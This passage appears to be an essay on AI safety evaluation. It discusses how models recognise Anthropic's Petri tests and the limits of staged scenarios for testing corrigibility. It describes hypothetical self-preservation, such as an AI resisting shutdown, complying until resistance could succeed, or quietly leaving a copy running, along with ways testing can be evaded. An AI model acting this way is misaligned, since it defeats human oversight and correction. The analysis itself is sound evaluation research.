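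Anthropic tried to reduce recognition directly in *Petri 2.0*. Researchers rewrote the seeds to remove implausible details and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a new version of any that look unrealistic. They compared these measures on ten target models. On Claude models, the two together reduced recognition by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone.

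These figures count only cases where the model states in its reasoning that it is being tested. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much. A developer could improve the measured figure by training a model to stop mentioning tests, without making it any less able to recognise them. OpenAI's results have a related weakness because they rely on the researchers' ability to read and trust the models' written reasoning.

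For most target models, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar as the tests became more realistic. This could mean that recognising a test had little effect on behaviour, or that the models still recognised the tests without mentioning it. The rate of drastic actions that nobody had requested did fall for several models, but the transcripts suggest this was because the researchers had made the temptations less obvious and some models overlooked them. Making a test more realistic can therefore make it a weaker test of the behaviour it targets.

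Some clues that a model is being tested cannot be removed. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, from clues in the task itself. To find out whether a model abuses authority, a tester has to give it unusual authority, and the model may recognize this as a sign of a test. Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, reduces the clues in the environment by running tests with the real *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and the real software that surrounds the model in use. Anthropic says this makes the setup far more realistic, but it cannot make an unusual task look ordinary.

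Auditing a random sample of real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy, measures ordinary use well and avoids the problem of scenarios that look staged. But such a sample contains few of the rare, high-stakes situations for which testers stage scenarios.

### Testing a disposition

Untested situations matter most when assessing a *disposition*, a lasting tendency to behave a certain way across many circumstances. An important example is *corrigibility*, the tendency to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. Engineers do not need to ask whether a car is corrigible, because its response to a stop command does not depend on what it would lose by stopping. A capable agent with a goal, however, might resist shutdown because it could not then finish its task.

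The decisive situation is one in which a capable system has a real chance to resist. Staging that situation with a real chance could cause the harm, but a capable system may recognize a fake one. Crash testers solve a similar problem with dummies, which don't need to fool anyone because a dummy's chest responds to an impact much as a human chest does. A fake server with fake passwords works as a substitute only while the system believes it is real.

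Researchers have many results from staged cases. Gupta and colleagues measured self-preservation in simulated conversations. Jones and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about avoiding shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere, under thousands of different system prompts, and forecast the worst answers well. They caution that such answers may not match what a model does in more open-ended settings. To infer from results like these that a system will accept shutdown in the decisive situation, an assessor needs six premises:

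1. **The system cannot tell the staged case from the real one, or would act the same if it could.** The Petri results show that this is often false for the first half. Evidence for the second half would have to come from cases that the system believes are real, which is the difficulty the premise is supposed to remove.
2. **The staged cases vary everything that affects the decision.** A tester can vary who orders the shutdown, what reason they give and how much work would be lost. The system's real chance of success is the one factor that the tester cannot safely vary over its full range.
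3. **Behaviour does not jump between the staged cases and the decisive one.** With a known limit on how fast a score can change, a tester can extend a result to untested values. No such limit exists here, and a system that wanted to resist would have a good reason to comply until resistance was likely to succeed. Its behaviour would then jump exactly where testing stops.
4. **The judge recognises resistance.** Refusing an order is easy to see. Delaying it, or quietly leaving a copy running, is not. Testers can support this premise with models that they have deliberately trained to resist in hidden ways, provided those models hide it as well as a real case would.
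5. **There are enough independent trials for the number of real opportunities.** After 3,000 staged shutdowns without resistance, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Over a million real opportunities that allows 1,000 attempts, and a single successful one might be irreversible.
6. **The system stays the same after the test.** New training, a longer memory or an additional tool can each change the disposition, as new driving software can invalidate earlier miles.

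A developer can at least partly support the fourth, fifth and sixth premises with ordinary engineering. More staged cases cannot confirm the first and third, which need evidence from inside the model. Wu and Hilton suggest one form this evidence might take for a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as training. A tester would define a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without having to trigger one. Activation extrapolation is a first attempt at such an estimate, and so far it works only for single tokens in very small models.

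Until such methods improve, the developer can lower the risk by making real opportunities to resist rare. Suppose, for illustration, that permissions and guards leave a usable opportunity in only one task in 10,000, and that the system resists in at most one opportunity in 1,000. Resistance would then occur in at most one task in 10 million. This calculation is valid only if the one-in-1,000 limit holds for the opportunities that remain. The designers of the permissions overlooked those opportunities, so the designers of the tests have probably not staged them either.
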